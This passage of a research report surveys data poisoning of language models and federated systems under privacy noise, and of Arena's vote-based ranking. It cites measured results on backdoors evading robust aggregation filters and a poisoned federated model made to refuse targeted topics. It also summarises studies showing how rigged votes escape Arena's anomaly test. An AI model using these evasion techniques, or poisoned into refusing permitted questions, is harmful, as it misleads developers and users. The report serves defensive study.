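| Filter | Kept when attackers add noise | Backdoor success | Kept when attackers skip noise | Backdoor success |
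|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 77% | All | 99.7% |
| DeepSight | 100% / 100% | 84% | 4% / 100% | 13% |
| Krum | 41% / 56% | 42% | 98% / 42% | 100% |
| Flame | 41% / 56% | 65% | 2% / 66% | 13% |
| MESAS | 90% / 79% | 71% | 73% / 97% | 96% |
| FreqFed | 42% / 56% | 61% | 97% / 42% | 100% |
| FLShield | 38% / 37% | 91% | 37% / 37% | 48% |

When attackers added the noise, no filter separated malicious updates from honest ones well. Krum, Flame and FreqFed removed malicious updates somewhat more often but also discarded 44% of the honest ones, and the model's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79% to between 55% and 65%. The two results for FLShield mean little because its models were only about 11% accurate, which is close to guessing.

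DeepSight and Flame detected attackers who skipped the noise, but Krum and FreqFed kept nearly all of the malicious updates and discarded more than half of the honest ones. Li and colleagues' measurements suggest that this happens because malicious updates without noise resemble each other, while independent noise scatters the honest updates in different directions. A filter that accepts updates based on their similarity can therefore keep the malicious ones and reject the honest ones.

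None of these filters is a safe choice when the type of attack is unknown. DeepSight stopped attackers who skipped the noise but let through all those who added it. Krum did best against attackers who added the noise but was among the worst against those who skipped it.

### When the cover works

How well noise hides malicious updates depends strongly on the privacy budget. In the same test at ε = 5, FreqFed kept only 7% of the malicious updates with noise and 69% of the honest ones, and the backdoor succeeded 12% of the time. At ε = 10, Flame also caught most of the attackers who added noise, keeping 10% of their updates and 76% of the honest ones. When clients had similar mixes of digits at ε = 5, both filters kept 2% of malicious updates and 67% of honest ones. A weaker privacy guarantee for honest clients thus made these attackers easier to detect. At these higher budgets, attackers could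 hide better by not adding noise, because FreqFed still kept at least 98% of the malicious updates without it.

The noise also weakened the backdoor less as the privacy budget grew. Without a filter, the success rate for attackers who added the noise rose from 77% at ε = 1 to 97% at ε = 5. A developer who relaxes privacy to make filtering easier therefore loses some of the noise's protection against the backdoor.

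Li and colleagues included one text task, classifying tweets as positive or negative. At ε = 1, the backdoor worked about 99% of the time even when attackers added the noise, and five of the six filters made almost no difference. But the unfiltered model classified only 58% of ordinary tweets correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. An attacker can probably redirect such a poor classifier easily, so the result is weak evidence about useful language models.

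They also designed a coordinated attack that was as strong as one that skips the noise and almost as hard to detect as one that adds it. It succeeded 90% of the time on average against the six filters. The countermeasures they tried had serious drawbacks. For example, extra noise from the server cut this attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 42%, but also reduced the model's accuracy from 88% to 11%.

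Noise affects the filters only if the server can see individual updates. Secure aggregation prevents this, so none of the six filters could run, whether or not clients added noise. Noise also can't conceal an attack if a trusted server inspects the updates before adding the noise itself, as in Zhang and colleagues' private preference training.

### Sabotage under local privacy

Some attackers want to ruin a model rather than plant a backdoor. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, tested such attacks on image classifiers with 20 clients, two of them malicious. One of their three training protocols, LDP-FL, is close to randomized response on a yes/no label because it replaces every number in a client's model with one of two values. The distance between those values grows with the noise multiplier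 c(ε). An attacker who skips the randomization should therefore gain the advantage the theory predicts.

The table shows error rates for LDP-FL under the simpler of two main attacks. All three datasets have ten categories, so random guessing gives an error of about 90%.

| Dataset | ε | c(ε) | No attack | Attackers add noise | Attackers skip noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.75 | 2.8 | 11% | 64% | 88% |
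| Clothing | 1 | 2.2 | 19% | 48% | 87% |
| Photographs, small network | 2.5 | 1.2 | 33% | 72% | 89% |
| Photographs, larger network | 2.5 | 1.2 | 22% | 54% | 52% |

Skipping the noise did more damage in three of the four cases and made almost no difference in the fourth, where the multiplier was close to 1. This broadly fits the theory, but four results from different datasets are not enough to establish how the damage depends on c(ε), especially since some errors were already near their maximum. The values of ε apply to each number in the model separately, so they overstate the privacy of a client's whole update.

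Even attackers who added the noise correctly did serious harm, because their false data still skewed the model. Proof that a device added the noise correctly would not prevent this harm.

Filtering worked fairly well against attackers who did not add the noise. In a test with DP-SGD on pictures of clothing, three of the 20 clients were malicious and the server used Multi-Krum, a version of the Krum filter. The error was 22.4% without an attack, 22.5% when the attackers skipped the noise and 30.6% when they added it. The noise acted as cover here, even though Krum had accepted malicious updates without noise in Li and colleagues' experiment. The goals of the attacks may explain the difference, since sabotage requires large changes in an unusual direction, while a backdoor can leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged.

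Attacks designed around the filter were much more damaging. With 15% of clients malicious, these attacks could push the error above 60% for two of the protocols. At ε = 0.75, 5% to 10% of clients (one or two out of 20) were enough for a highly effective attack on the same two protocols, despite the filters. The attackers could intercept every honest client's report, which is a strong assumption for a system that encrypts its traffic. The main tests on those protocols also used privacy budgets (ε) of 13 and 85, which provide very little formal privacy, so the result at 0.75 is the most relevant to a system with a serious privacy guarantee.

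### Federated alignment without any noise

Poisoning can also escape filters without added noise. Al Mamun and colleagues repeated their refusal attack with ten clients that jointly trained a 7-billion-parameter language model over 30 rounds. Each client had 500 examples of instructions and answers. One malicious client made the shared model refuse 58.75% of questions on the targeted topics, while refusals on other topics stayed below 10%. When the client also changed its own training objective, refusals on the targeted topics reached 66.25%.

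When two malicious clients only poisoned their data, the model refused 95% of the targeted questions, and when they also changed the training objective, it refused 98%. Four server defences, including Krum, FreqFed and MESAS, left targeted refusals between 91% and 97%, and the best of them reduced refusals by only four percentage points. Helpfulness scores hardly changed, and safety scores fell only modestly. Al Mamun and colleagues report that the same defences did detect ordinary backdoors and attempts to make the model answer harmful questions.

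The refusal attack escaped detection because it required only a small change to the model. Safety training had already taught the model to refuse, so the malicious clients only had to extend that behaviour to new questions. Their updates were closer to the previous shared model than honest updates were, so a filter for unusual updates had little to detect. Preference poisoning that exaggerates an existing habit, such as writing long answers, might escape detection in the same way, but this experiment did not test preference labels.

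Federated training still seems to have diluted the attack. In central training, poisoning 2% of the examples led to a 68% refusal rate, higher than the rate in federated training when one in ten clients was malicious. The comparison is rough because the central model trained for 100 passes through the data.

### How many attackers to expect

In most of these experiments, attackers control between 5% and 20% of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that this is unrealistic for large federated systems, where attackers would probably control about 0.1% of devices at most. They found that simple, lightweight defences made such systems highly robust against so few attackers. At 0.1%, a server that picks 30 clients per round would include a malicious one about once every 33 rounds, whereas Li and colleagues' main experiment had six in every round.

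Li and colleagues' results partly support this reply. With two malicious clients out of 30 at ε = 5, attackers who added noise succeeded 41% of the time without a filter and 11% to 30% of the time with a filter. With six malicious clients, they succeeded 97% of the time without a filter. But two attackers who skipped the noise still succeeded at least 94% of the time against the Krum and FreqFed filters, so some filters fail even when there are few attackers. Even two in 30 is 6.7%, far more than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

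Their argument concerns attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, not backdoors, and it is strongest when every client is a real device that an attacker must take over. Preference collection can involve far fewer contributors. One of MultiPref's 227 annotators is 0.44% of the total, and if ten labelling firms trained a model together, one dishonest firm would be 10%, the same share as in the refusal experiment. Assuming 10% malicious contributors may therefore be too pessimistic for a phone keyboard used by millions but reasonable for a small group of firms.

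### From model updates to preference labels

The federated experiments support the claim that noise makes individual contributions harder to judge, which also follows from the calculations for preference labels. But they cannot show how large the effect would be for those labels. A model update contains thousands or millions of numbers, so a filter can compare its size, direction and effect on the model. A preference label under randomized response is a single bit, so the collector can only judge an annotator by counting many of their labels.

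An attacker who skips the noise is also likely to leave fewer traces in labels than in updates. DeepSight and Flame caught attackers whose updates lacked noise, but a single label looks the same with or without it. A group of accounts that skip the noise is more like the federated attackers, because their labels agree too often. The collector should treat that agreement as suspicious, whereas Krum and FreqFed favored updates that agreed.

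The findings about filters would apply most directly to federated preference training, such as Wu and colleagues' scheme, where clients send model updates instead of labels. If those clients also added noise, the server would also have to compare noisy updates, but the size of a backdoored update might be quite different. Al Mamun and colleagues used a language model but no privacy noise, while Li and colleagues used noise, but their only text models were small classifiers. None of these experiments combined preference labels, separate annotators, privacy noise and an attempt to find the attackers.

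## Deployed feedback systems: what operators keep, hide and detect

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where anyone can compare language models and vote for the better answer. Its voters are largely anonymous. Its operators have published many past votes and a method for spotting unusual voters, so outsiders can study both the screening and ways around it.

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two models that the site has picked. The visitor votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, with one score per model instead of one per answer, and publishes a ranking.

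False votes distort this ranking first, but they can also end up in training data. Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lets Arena share prompts and votes with model developers, who may use them to improve their products.

### How Arena looks for unusual voters

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, published a test that treats each internet (IP) address as one user and compares its votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. Each pair has a fixed order, and a vote counts as 1 if the second model wins and 0 if the first one does. Every new vote gets a p-value, a measure of how surprising it is:

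p = (1 + earlier votes at least as high as this one) / (1 + all earlier votes on this pair)

If 20% of earlier voters preferred the second model, a new vote for it has a p-value of about 0.2. The test then combines the user's first j votes:

M = −2 · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

The test flags a user if M exceeds a cutoff that rises with j. It makes this comparison at five random points among the user's first 100 votes, so that an attacker can't behave well just before each check.

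With the false-alarm setting (α) at 0.1, the cutoff after one vote is 7.8, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.02, so a single vote can trigger the test only if about 2% or fewer of earlier voters made the same choice. Someone who keeps voting for models with a 20% win rate adds 3.2 to M each time and passes the cutoff on the fifteenth vote. If Arena could not link these votes to each other, it would test each one as a first vote, and none would pass the cutoff.

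The published formula also misses some attacks when votes are linked. A vote for the first model in a pair always has a p-value of 1 and adds nothing to M, however unusual it is, so an attacker could promote a model that comes first in its pairs without ever triggering the test. The cutoff rises by more than 2 with every vote, but a vote for a model that usually wins more than 37% of the time adds less than 2 to M. Someone could vote for a fairly strong model hundreds of times without being flagged. The live system may use a different version of the formula.

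Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 anomalous users, chosen for repetitive or meaningless prompts such as typing "hi" 100 times, and 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each. At α = 0.1, it flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one normal user. They report a true positive rate of 90%, but that is close to the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14). The test missed the other 12 anomalous users, which they attribute to users who misbehaved only some of the time. Because they chose the anomalous users for their odd prompts, the trial shows little about how well the test would detect someone who writes sensible prompts but votes for a favourite model.

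Most voters also leave too little history to judge. By January 2024, Arena had about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of 2.7 each. For a user with three votes, the chance that any of the five random checks falls on one of them is only about 14%. In the earlier invented example, the bad annotator stood out by 3.5 standard deviations after 100 clean labels, but would stand out by only about 0.6 after 2.7 labels.

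IP addresses are also an unreliable way to tell people apart, since a university may share a few addresses among thousands of people and an attacker can rent many. *SciArena* (2025), a similar voting site for answers to scientific questions, still adopted the same IP-based test.

### What it takes to move the ranking

Two studies from January 2025 measured how many false votes it would take to change Arena's ranking. Both ran their attacks on copies of past votes, not on the live site.

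An attacker first has to find out which models wrote the two answers. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues did this in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) with a simple classifier that counts the words in an answer. It recognised a target model more than 95% of the time when the prompts were well chosen. Their simulated attacker voted only when the target seemed to be present, so most prompts ended without a vote. They started from a log of 1.67 million votes by 477,322 users.

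| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

On a site with no defences, the main expense would be about $440 to collect sample answers for the classifier. Arena had defences, so this is only a lower limit on what a real attack would have cost.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) made the attack more efficient by using battles in which the target doesn't appear. If the target is just behind a rival, a vote for any third model over that rival lowers the rival's score and helps the target overtake it. With 20,000 rigged votes, a little over 1% of the votes already on record, this strategy raised target models by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who promoted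 only the target. Target models still rose five or six places when they never appeared in a rigged battle.

Those results assume the attacker knows every model's identity. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess identities from the answers, the gains averaged three to five places.

The second strategy would also let most of the false votes past a collector that checked only votes involving the promoted model.

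### Defences and their costs

The Arena team worked with Yangsibo Huang and colleagues on defences. At the time, the site had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and some detection of malicious users, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. In the paper, Arena said it was "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard".

Requiring a login makes each false account more expensive, and limiting each account's activity forces an attacker to buy more accounts. But the limit also leaves less evidence in each account. If Arena allowed 100 prompts per account, moving a model from second place to first would take 450 accounts, each casting one or two false votes on average, too few for any test of individual voting histories to identify them. At the prices in the old black-market survey mentioned earlier, 450 phone-verified accounts would cost at most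 $225. Logins also reduce privacy, and Yangsibo Huang and colleagues warn that people may vote differently once they no longer feel anonymous. Anonymous credentials might help by letting people prove they are eligible to vote without giving their names.

Banning repeated prompts would probably make the attack much more expensive if the attacker had to train a detector for each new prompt. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues estimate that each detector would cost $2.20, or about $99,000 for the 45,000 prompts needed to move from second place to first. However, Min and colleagues trained a single classifier that picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on prompts outside its training data. An attacker with such a classifier would not have to pay for each new prompt.

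Both studies also tested whether comparing a user's voting history with the choices of ordinary voters could reveal an attack. The test caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but they could avoid detection by following the public ranking in those battles. Min and colleagues found that mixing in about 20% normal votes cut the detection rate for one version of their attack to 20%, while the target lost less than 15% of its gain in rank. Another version was hard to detect even without normal votes mixed in.

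Yangsibo Huang and colleagues proposed adding random noise to Arena's published ranking as a countermeasure. An attacker who voted to match the altered ranking would then vote differently from honest people, who judge the answers. Unlike the noise in local privacy, this noise helps detection because it leaves the votes accurate. But readers would get a less accurate ranking, and adding more noise would change the order more.

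Min and colleagues also tested a filter that works on unlinked votes, because an attacker with many accounts can escape tests of individual users. The filter discards any vote against a model whose expected win rate over its opponent exceeds a threshold. Their strongest attack still gained ten places with the threshold at 90%, and six at 70%. If one model is expected to beat another 75% of the time, the 70% threshold would discard the quarter of honest votes that favor the weaker model. As in the invented example of unlinked labels, the filter can't remove the false votes without removing honest dissent.

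### What Arena keeps and what it releases

Arena retains much of the information it would need to link votes. Under its privacy policy (page last updated July 17, 2026), it collects votes, IP addresses, device identifiers, account details, and records of who submitted content and when. It may use personal information to investigate fraud. Although voters are anonymous to each other and to the public, Arena may therefore be able to identify them.

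Outsiders get less data than operators do. Arena promises in its *FAQ* to de-identify any data it publishes or gives to model developers, so that nobody can link the data to the voter. It lists prompts, results and model pairings among the data available to researchers. On the same page, it invites people to vote as often as they like, although unannounced limits may still apply.

Arena's leaderboard rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, updated April 30), cover which models qualify and how the site picks pairs of models, but they do not describe any checks for fraudulent votes. They state that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the released data. Outsiders can use those data to check the score calculations, but to check whether a hundred votes came from one person, they would need a code for each voter or access to Arena's own records.

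The same gap affects a developer who trains on votes from Arena. The developer cannot repeat Arena's screening on de-identified data, so it has to rely on Arena's results. If the developer later discovers a backdoor, only Arena might be able to trace the labels behind it.

### Feedback inside chat products

Companies that run chatbots can usually link a rating to an account and a conversation. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the privacy policies of leading developers. A summary by Stanford HAI, *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (October 2025), reports that six leading American companies feed users' inputs back into their models. In September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms so that it would train on users' conversations unless they opted out.

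Rating an answer could override a user's other privacy choices. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on conversations except in a few cases, including material users sent through a feedback button. In 2025, OpenAI told ChatGPT users that if they rated an answer, it might train on the whole conversation even if they had opted out of training.

In 2025, Anthropic told users that it removed the user ID from their feedback before using it, and that it could keep the feedback and the related conversation for five years. The same year, Google told users of its Gemini app that it disconnected chats from their accounts before human reviewers saw them, and that it could keep reviewed chats for up to three years. These terms may have changed, since companies revise them often.

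A company can remove IDs from the copy of the ratings that reviewers see and still detect abuse. A security team could examine the ratings first, while they are attached to accounts, and pass on only those that look genuine. Companies already use connection data for related purposes. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy*, for example, lists detecting unusual logins as a reason for working out a user's general location from the IP address. The same information could help reveal one person with many accounts, though the policy's example concerns protecting accounts, not screening feedback.

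Screening before unlinking works only for attacks that the team can recognise at the time. If a tester finds a backdoor a year later, the company can trace which accounts supplied the labels, and what else they submitted, only if it has kept the link between ratings and accounts. It could keep that link in a separate, restricted database, but anyone who stole the database or obtained it through a court order could also connect people to their ratings.

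### Paid annotators and public datasets

The clearest documented cases of bad data come from paid work, where the usual motive is money. In June 2025, *Inc.* magazine reported from internal documents that Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, had struggled to stop unqualified contributors from submitting spam while producing training data for Google. AlgorithmWatch described another form of fraud, the trade in data workers' accounts. These cases show that contracts and payment records do not keep bad work out, though neither shows that anyone was trying to plant a particular behaviour in a model.

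Paid annotators leave much longer histories than Arena's voters. Chiang and colleagues give the number of conversations and contributors for three public datasets, which yields these averages:

| Dataset | Conversations | Contributors | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 338,704 | 143 | 2,369 |
| OpenAssistant (volunteers) | 66,497 | 13,500 | 4.9 |
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | 243,329 | 90,051 | 2.7 |

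With more than 2,000 labels per person, even small habits would stand out. Each person also has more influence. The average HH-RLHF contributor supplied 0.7% of the data, slightly more than the 0.5% that was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO in the experiments described earlier.

The public HH-RLHF files contain only the chosen and rejected conversations, with no code identifying the annotator. Anthropic may have been able to compare its annotators, but the many researchers who have trained models on the files cannot. OpenAssistant, MultiPref and an early release of 33,000 Arena conversations include codes for users or annotators, but HelpSteer2 does not. Codes would help most in HH-RLHF, because in some of the datasets that include them the typical contributor has too few labels to be judged.

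### Pseudonymous labels under European law

European privacy law does not require collectors to unlink labels from the people who gave them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), replacing a name with a code is pseudonymisation, and the data is still personal if someone could use additional information to attribute it to a person. Guidelines that the European Data Protection Board adopted in January 2025 follow the same principle. A company that stores labels under codes and also holds the list of accounts must therefore treat the labels as personal data. This remains true if the company hashes the account numbers, turning each into a fixed string of characters, but can repeat the calculation and match the results.

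The position can differ for someone who receives the coded labels but not the list. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*, a case that closely resembles the sharing of preference labels. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte.

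The court held that a personal opinion is information about the person who expresses it. It also held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no reasonable means of identifying the people behind them. The Board's duty to tell commenters about the recipients of their comments did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify the commenters. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar test, which depends on who holds the data, to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

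By this reasoning, a label stored under a code is personal data for the company that collected it but may not be for a researcher who downloads it. Whether it is depends largely on the prompts. Text like that of the engineer with Parkinson's disease can identify a person without a name, and identification is easier when a code links one person's prompts.

The GDPR recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data, so a collector can argue for keeping the codes while it looks for poisoning. It would still have to justify how much it keeps and for how long. Truly anonymous data fall outside the regulation, which gives companies a legal incentive to unlink labels, but doing so destroys the evidence they would need to trace an attacker.

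### Why few reported attacks is weak evidence

Spam and account trading in paid annotation are documented. The attacks on Arena's ranking and the poisoned preference models in earlier experiments show what is possible. At least one claim of actual manipulation is disputed. A forum user described manipulating Arena's ranking and winning thousands of dollars by betting on it, and the platform replied that an attacker might not notice their votes being filtered out. The exchange does not establish whether any false votes counted.

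Betting gives outsiders a motive to manipulate Arena's rankings. In *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, Castle, a company that sells bot protection, describes a market where people bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. The market will pay out according to Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on December 31. Castle acknowledges that the two manipulation studies do not show what an attack on Arena would cost today, since the site's defences affect the cost.

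Castle also describes how, in June 2026, Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams of a song and corrected the song's chart position from first to fourth, but only after a betting market had paid out on the original chart. Nobody has shown that a bettor was responsible for the streams. A developer who finds false preference labels after training could have a similar problem, since deleting them does not remove what the model learned from them.

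Arena said it knew of no attempts, but it is hard to know how reassuring that is, because it depends on how many attacks its checks would catch. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has attacked its system. If its checks would catch nine attacks in ten, finding nothing reduces that chance to about 2%. If they would catch only one in five, finding nothing reduces it to about 17%.

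The documented cases also come from the operators who know the most about their contributors. Payment attracts fraud, which probably explains much of this pattern, but contracts and long work histories also make fraud easier to discover. A system with unlinked labels could have just as much fraud but far fewer reports of it. Operators could learn more by measuring their detection rates, for example by having a trusted team submit false labels from many accounts and counting how many the screening catches before training begins.

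## Cryptographic designs that check contributions without revealing them

Robust aggregation looks for outliers by comparing individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. If the server in Wu and colleagues' federated preference training used secure aggregation, it could not run any filter that requires access to each client's model.

The server could in principle do all its calculations on encrypted updates, but *PriRoAgg* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation required at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of ordinary federated learning. Most designs instead use secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing until enough people combine them. Almost all the experiments below used image classifiers, so applying their results to preference data is an extrapolation.

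### Distances between hidden updates

*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) presents BREA as the first design of this kind to need only one server. BREA filters updates with Multi-Krum, which keeps those closest to their neighbours.

1. Ana picks a random number, say 3, and forms the line 5 + 3θ. Client 1 gets the value at θ = 1, which is 8, client 2 gets 11 and client 3 gets 14. Ben picks 7 and sends out 9, 16 and 23 from the line 2 + 7θ.
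2. Ana and Ben also publish commitments, which let every client check that its share really comes from the sender's line.
3. Each client subtracts Ben's share from Ana's, squares the difference and sends the result to the server. The three results are 1, 25 and 81.
4. The server fits a quadratic curve through these points and reads off its value at θ = 0. The answer is 9, the squared distance between 5 and 2.
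5. Once the server has the distances between all pairs of clients, it runs Multi-Krum and announces whose updates it will include.
6. Each client adds up the shares it holds from the chosen clients. If the server chose Ana and Ben, the totals are 17, 27 and 37, which lie on the line 7 + 10θ, so the sum of the two updates is 7.

The real protocol does this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so a single share looks random. It also adds more random terms to each line, so any T clients who pool their shares still learn nothing. Malicious clients may send false results in steps 3 and 6, but the server can correct them if it has two spare results for each false one.

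With N clients, A of them malicious, D dropping out and m chosen by the filter, the guarantees hold if

N ≥ 2A + 1 + max(m + 2, D + 2T)

So and colleagues tested BREA on handwritten digits with 40 clients, 12 of which sent random numbers. Under this attack, BREA was about as accurate as ordinary federated learning without attackers, while ordinary federated learning failed. But they set T to 7, so any eight clients, and therefore the 12 malicious ones, could have reconstructed everyone's updates by pooling their shares. Setting T to 12 would have required at least 49 clients.

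Hiding the data also doesn't make a filter better. When Hou and colleagues tested Multi-Krum against six kinds of sabotage on a harder set of photographs, accuracy fell from 79.5% to between 13% and 15%, while guessing would give 10%. A large distance may mean unusual data rather than an attack, as So and colleagues acknowledge. In preference data, that would include ratings from a sincere annotator with rare tastes.

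The amount of data sent depends heavily on the size of the model. In each round, every client sends every other client a share as large as its own update. With 40 clients and 32-bit numbers, that is about 0.6 megabytes per client for a reward model with one trainable layer of 4,000 weights, but 312 gigabytes for one with 2 billion trainable parameters. The number of distances also grows quickly with the number of clients. With 1,000 clients, the server would receive about 500 million results per round, although a more complicated version of BREA reduces this to the order of a million.

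In a yes/no vote, the distances reveal almost everything. Two votes are either identical or different, so the distances split the voters into two groups, and the sum then usually shows which group voted yes. Distances between updates with thousands of numbers reveal much less about any one update, but Hou and colleagues warn that a curious server might still use them to help reconstruct updates. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2024) adds that the server recovers the whole curve in step 4, which may reveal more than its value at zero.

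Adding a second server greatly reduces the computation needed. In *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020), each client splits its update into two random-looking parts, such as 812 and −807 for the number 5, and sends one to each server. The servers then work together so that one obtains only the distances between updates and the other only the sum of the chosen updates. The result is the same as the ordinary filter's, and clients upload at most about twice as much data as usual.

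The two servers must not exchange the data they hold, so a developer might ask an independent organisation to run one of them. Even then, if a single voter in a yes/no poll disclosed their vote to the operator of the server that holds the distances, the operator could work out every other vote.

### Averages of small groups

Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo (2021), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering*, apply ordinary secure aggregation within small groups. Their design, SHARE, assigns clients to groups at random and shows the server only each group's average. The server then filters the averages as if each came from a single client. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, also average random groups before filtering, but they do so to reduce statistical error. They note that their method also works with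 secure aggregation.

Larger groups hide each member better, but one malicious client can spoil a whole group. If 5% of clients are malicious, the probability that a random group of 10 contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With groups of 14 it falls to 49%, so more than half would contain an attacker and the filter could no longer rely on most groups being clean.

The table gives the largest group size at which most groups are still clean. The last column gives the chance that everyone in a group votes the same way, assuming 75% of people prefer the same answer. When a group is unanimous, its average reveals every member's vote.

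| Malicious clients | Largest group | Chance that the average reveals every vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 692 | Almost none |
| 1% | 68 | Almost none |
| 5% | 13 | 2% |
| 10% | 6 | 18% |
| 20% | 3 | 44% |

Grouping therefore suits a system with many clients and few attackers, such as a chat product with millions of users. It works poorly with ten labelling firms, one of them dishonest. If the firms were split into two groups of five, the server could not tell which group was bad. With five groups of two, only one other firm's contribution would mask each firm's own.

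Velicheti and colleagues tested SHARE on photographs with 60 clients, 12 of which trained on false labels. Two common filters worked with groups of three but did worse as the groups grew. One of these filters discards two-thirds of the averages, and they explain its results by saying it could tolerate 40 malicious clients out of 60 without grouping. That can't be right in general, because comparing updates alone can't identify the honest clients once attackers are the majority. A more likely explanation is that 51% of groups of three had no malicious clients, compared with 40% of groups of four. A third filter, which scores each average on data held by the server, worked at every group size they tried.

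The server can regroup the same updates several times, so that honest clients who shared a group with an attacker still get a chance to contribute. But each regrouping gives the server new equations about the same unknown updates. Four groupings could be enough to solve for every update when 60 clients are split into groups of three. Velicheti and colleagues often got good results with only one grouping.

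The server could also cheat by creating clients of its own. If it placed nine of them in a group of ten, it could subtract their updates and recover the tenth. Zhu and colleagues explicitly assume that the server doesn't do this.

### Revealing only totals

Xia and colleagues designed ByITFL to reveal only the final weighted average, even to a server with unlimited computing power. The server first trains on a small trusted dataset and publishes the resulting update. Each client scales its own update to length 1, so that no client gains influence by sending large numbers. A client's weight is the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative. The clients calculate the weights and the weighted sum on secret shares, using a polynomial that approximates the weighting rule.

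The trusted dataset in preference training could be a few hundred labels from the developer's own staff. An annotator whose preferences opposed theirs would get almost no weight. Because the weights stay hidden, nobody could check whether the system had discounted attackers or a sincere minority. A malicious client might still insert a backdoor if the rest of its update agreed with the staff's labels.

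ByITFL also needs many honest clients. With a polynomial of degree 4, a system of 100 clients could tolerate at most 12 who both send false data and pool their shares. The amount of data each client sends can grow with the cube of the number of clients, which makes the design impractical for large groups.

PriRoAgg, by Hou and colleagues, lets the server see totals of chosen statistics but no individual values. One version defends against sabotage and another against backdoors. The first weights each client's update by 1 divided by its length, so that large updates don't dominate. The second counts how many clients' updates would raise each model parameter and how many would lower it. If the two counts are too close, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the sum of the updates.

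The published formula for the second version can't be quite right, because it compares the size of the larger camp with a threshold that this camp always passes when attackers are a minority. The tests presumably used the difference in size between the camps. Even then, the rule may reverse a change that only a minority of honest annotators support.

In tests on photographs with 40 clients, PriRoAgg kept accuracy between 78.6% and 79.5% under six kinds of sabotage. It cut the success rates of two backdoors from about 62% without a defence to 13% and 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Each client sent shares totalling only about 1.5 times the size of its update, plus a proof that it had calculated its statistics correctly.

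The low traffic came from settings that left only one spare share. One spare share is enough to detect a single false total but not to correct it. To correct false totals from 12 malicious clients out of 40, each client would have to send data about ten times the size of its update.

In a yes/no vote, PriRoAgg would reveal only the result to the server, which protects the voters but can't show whether any of them lied. As with ordinary secure aggregation, limiting what the public can infer from the finished model would require adding noise, which could again hide malicious updates from the filter.

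### Proof that a contribution is well formed

A simpler weakness of secure aggregation is that a dishonest client can submit an invalid value. In a hidden vote where 1 means answer A and 0 means answer B, a client could submit 1,000 and count as a thousand votes for A, and the server would see only the total.

A zero-knowledge proof prevents this. A client can prove that its vote b satisfies b × (1 − b) = 0, which is true only if b is 0 or 1, without revealing b. In Prio, an early system for private statistics, the client secret-shares its vote along with the intermediate results of this calculation. The parties holding the shares then test at a random point whether the results are consistent. A client that submitted 5 would almost certainly fail, because it would have to prove that 5 × (−4) = 0.

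Similar proofs can limit the size of a model update. EIFFeL and RoFL, two systems for federated learning, check that each update is no larger than a set limit, and ACORN, a related system, adds such checks to secure aggregation. The server learns which clients failed the check but nothing else about their updates. According to Hou and colleagues' analysis, if the share of malicious clients stays the same, the data each EIFFeL client sends grows with the square of the number of clients, while in PriRoAgg it stays roughly proportional to the size of the model.

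Size limits work against attackers who rely on large updates. In Hou and colleagues' tests on photographs, EIFFeL's limit kept accuracy above 75% under every kind of sabotage, but backdoors were harder to stop. On pictures of clothing, a backdoor succeeded 94% of the time without a defence and 100% with either EIFFeL's or RoFL's limit. On photographs, the limits reduced the success rates of two backdoors from about 62% to between 25% and 43%.

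A false preference passes every such check, because a vote of 0 is valid whether or not the voter really preferred B, and only the voter knows. Checking the length of an update doesn't help much either. At the start of DPO training, a true label and its opposite move the model exactly the same distance in opposite directions. In the federated refusal attack described earlier, the malicious updates were even closer to the previous model than the honest ones were.

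### Proof that the noise is real

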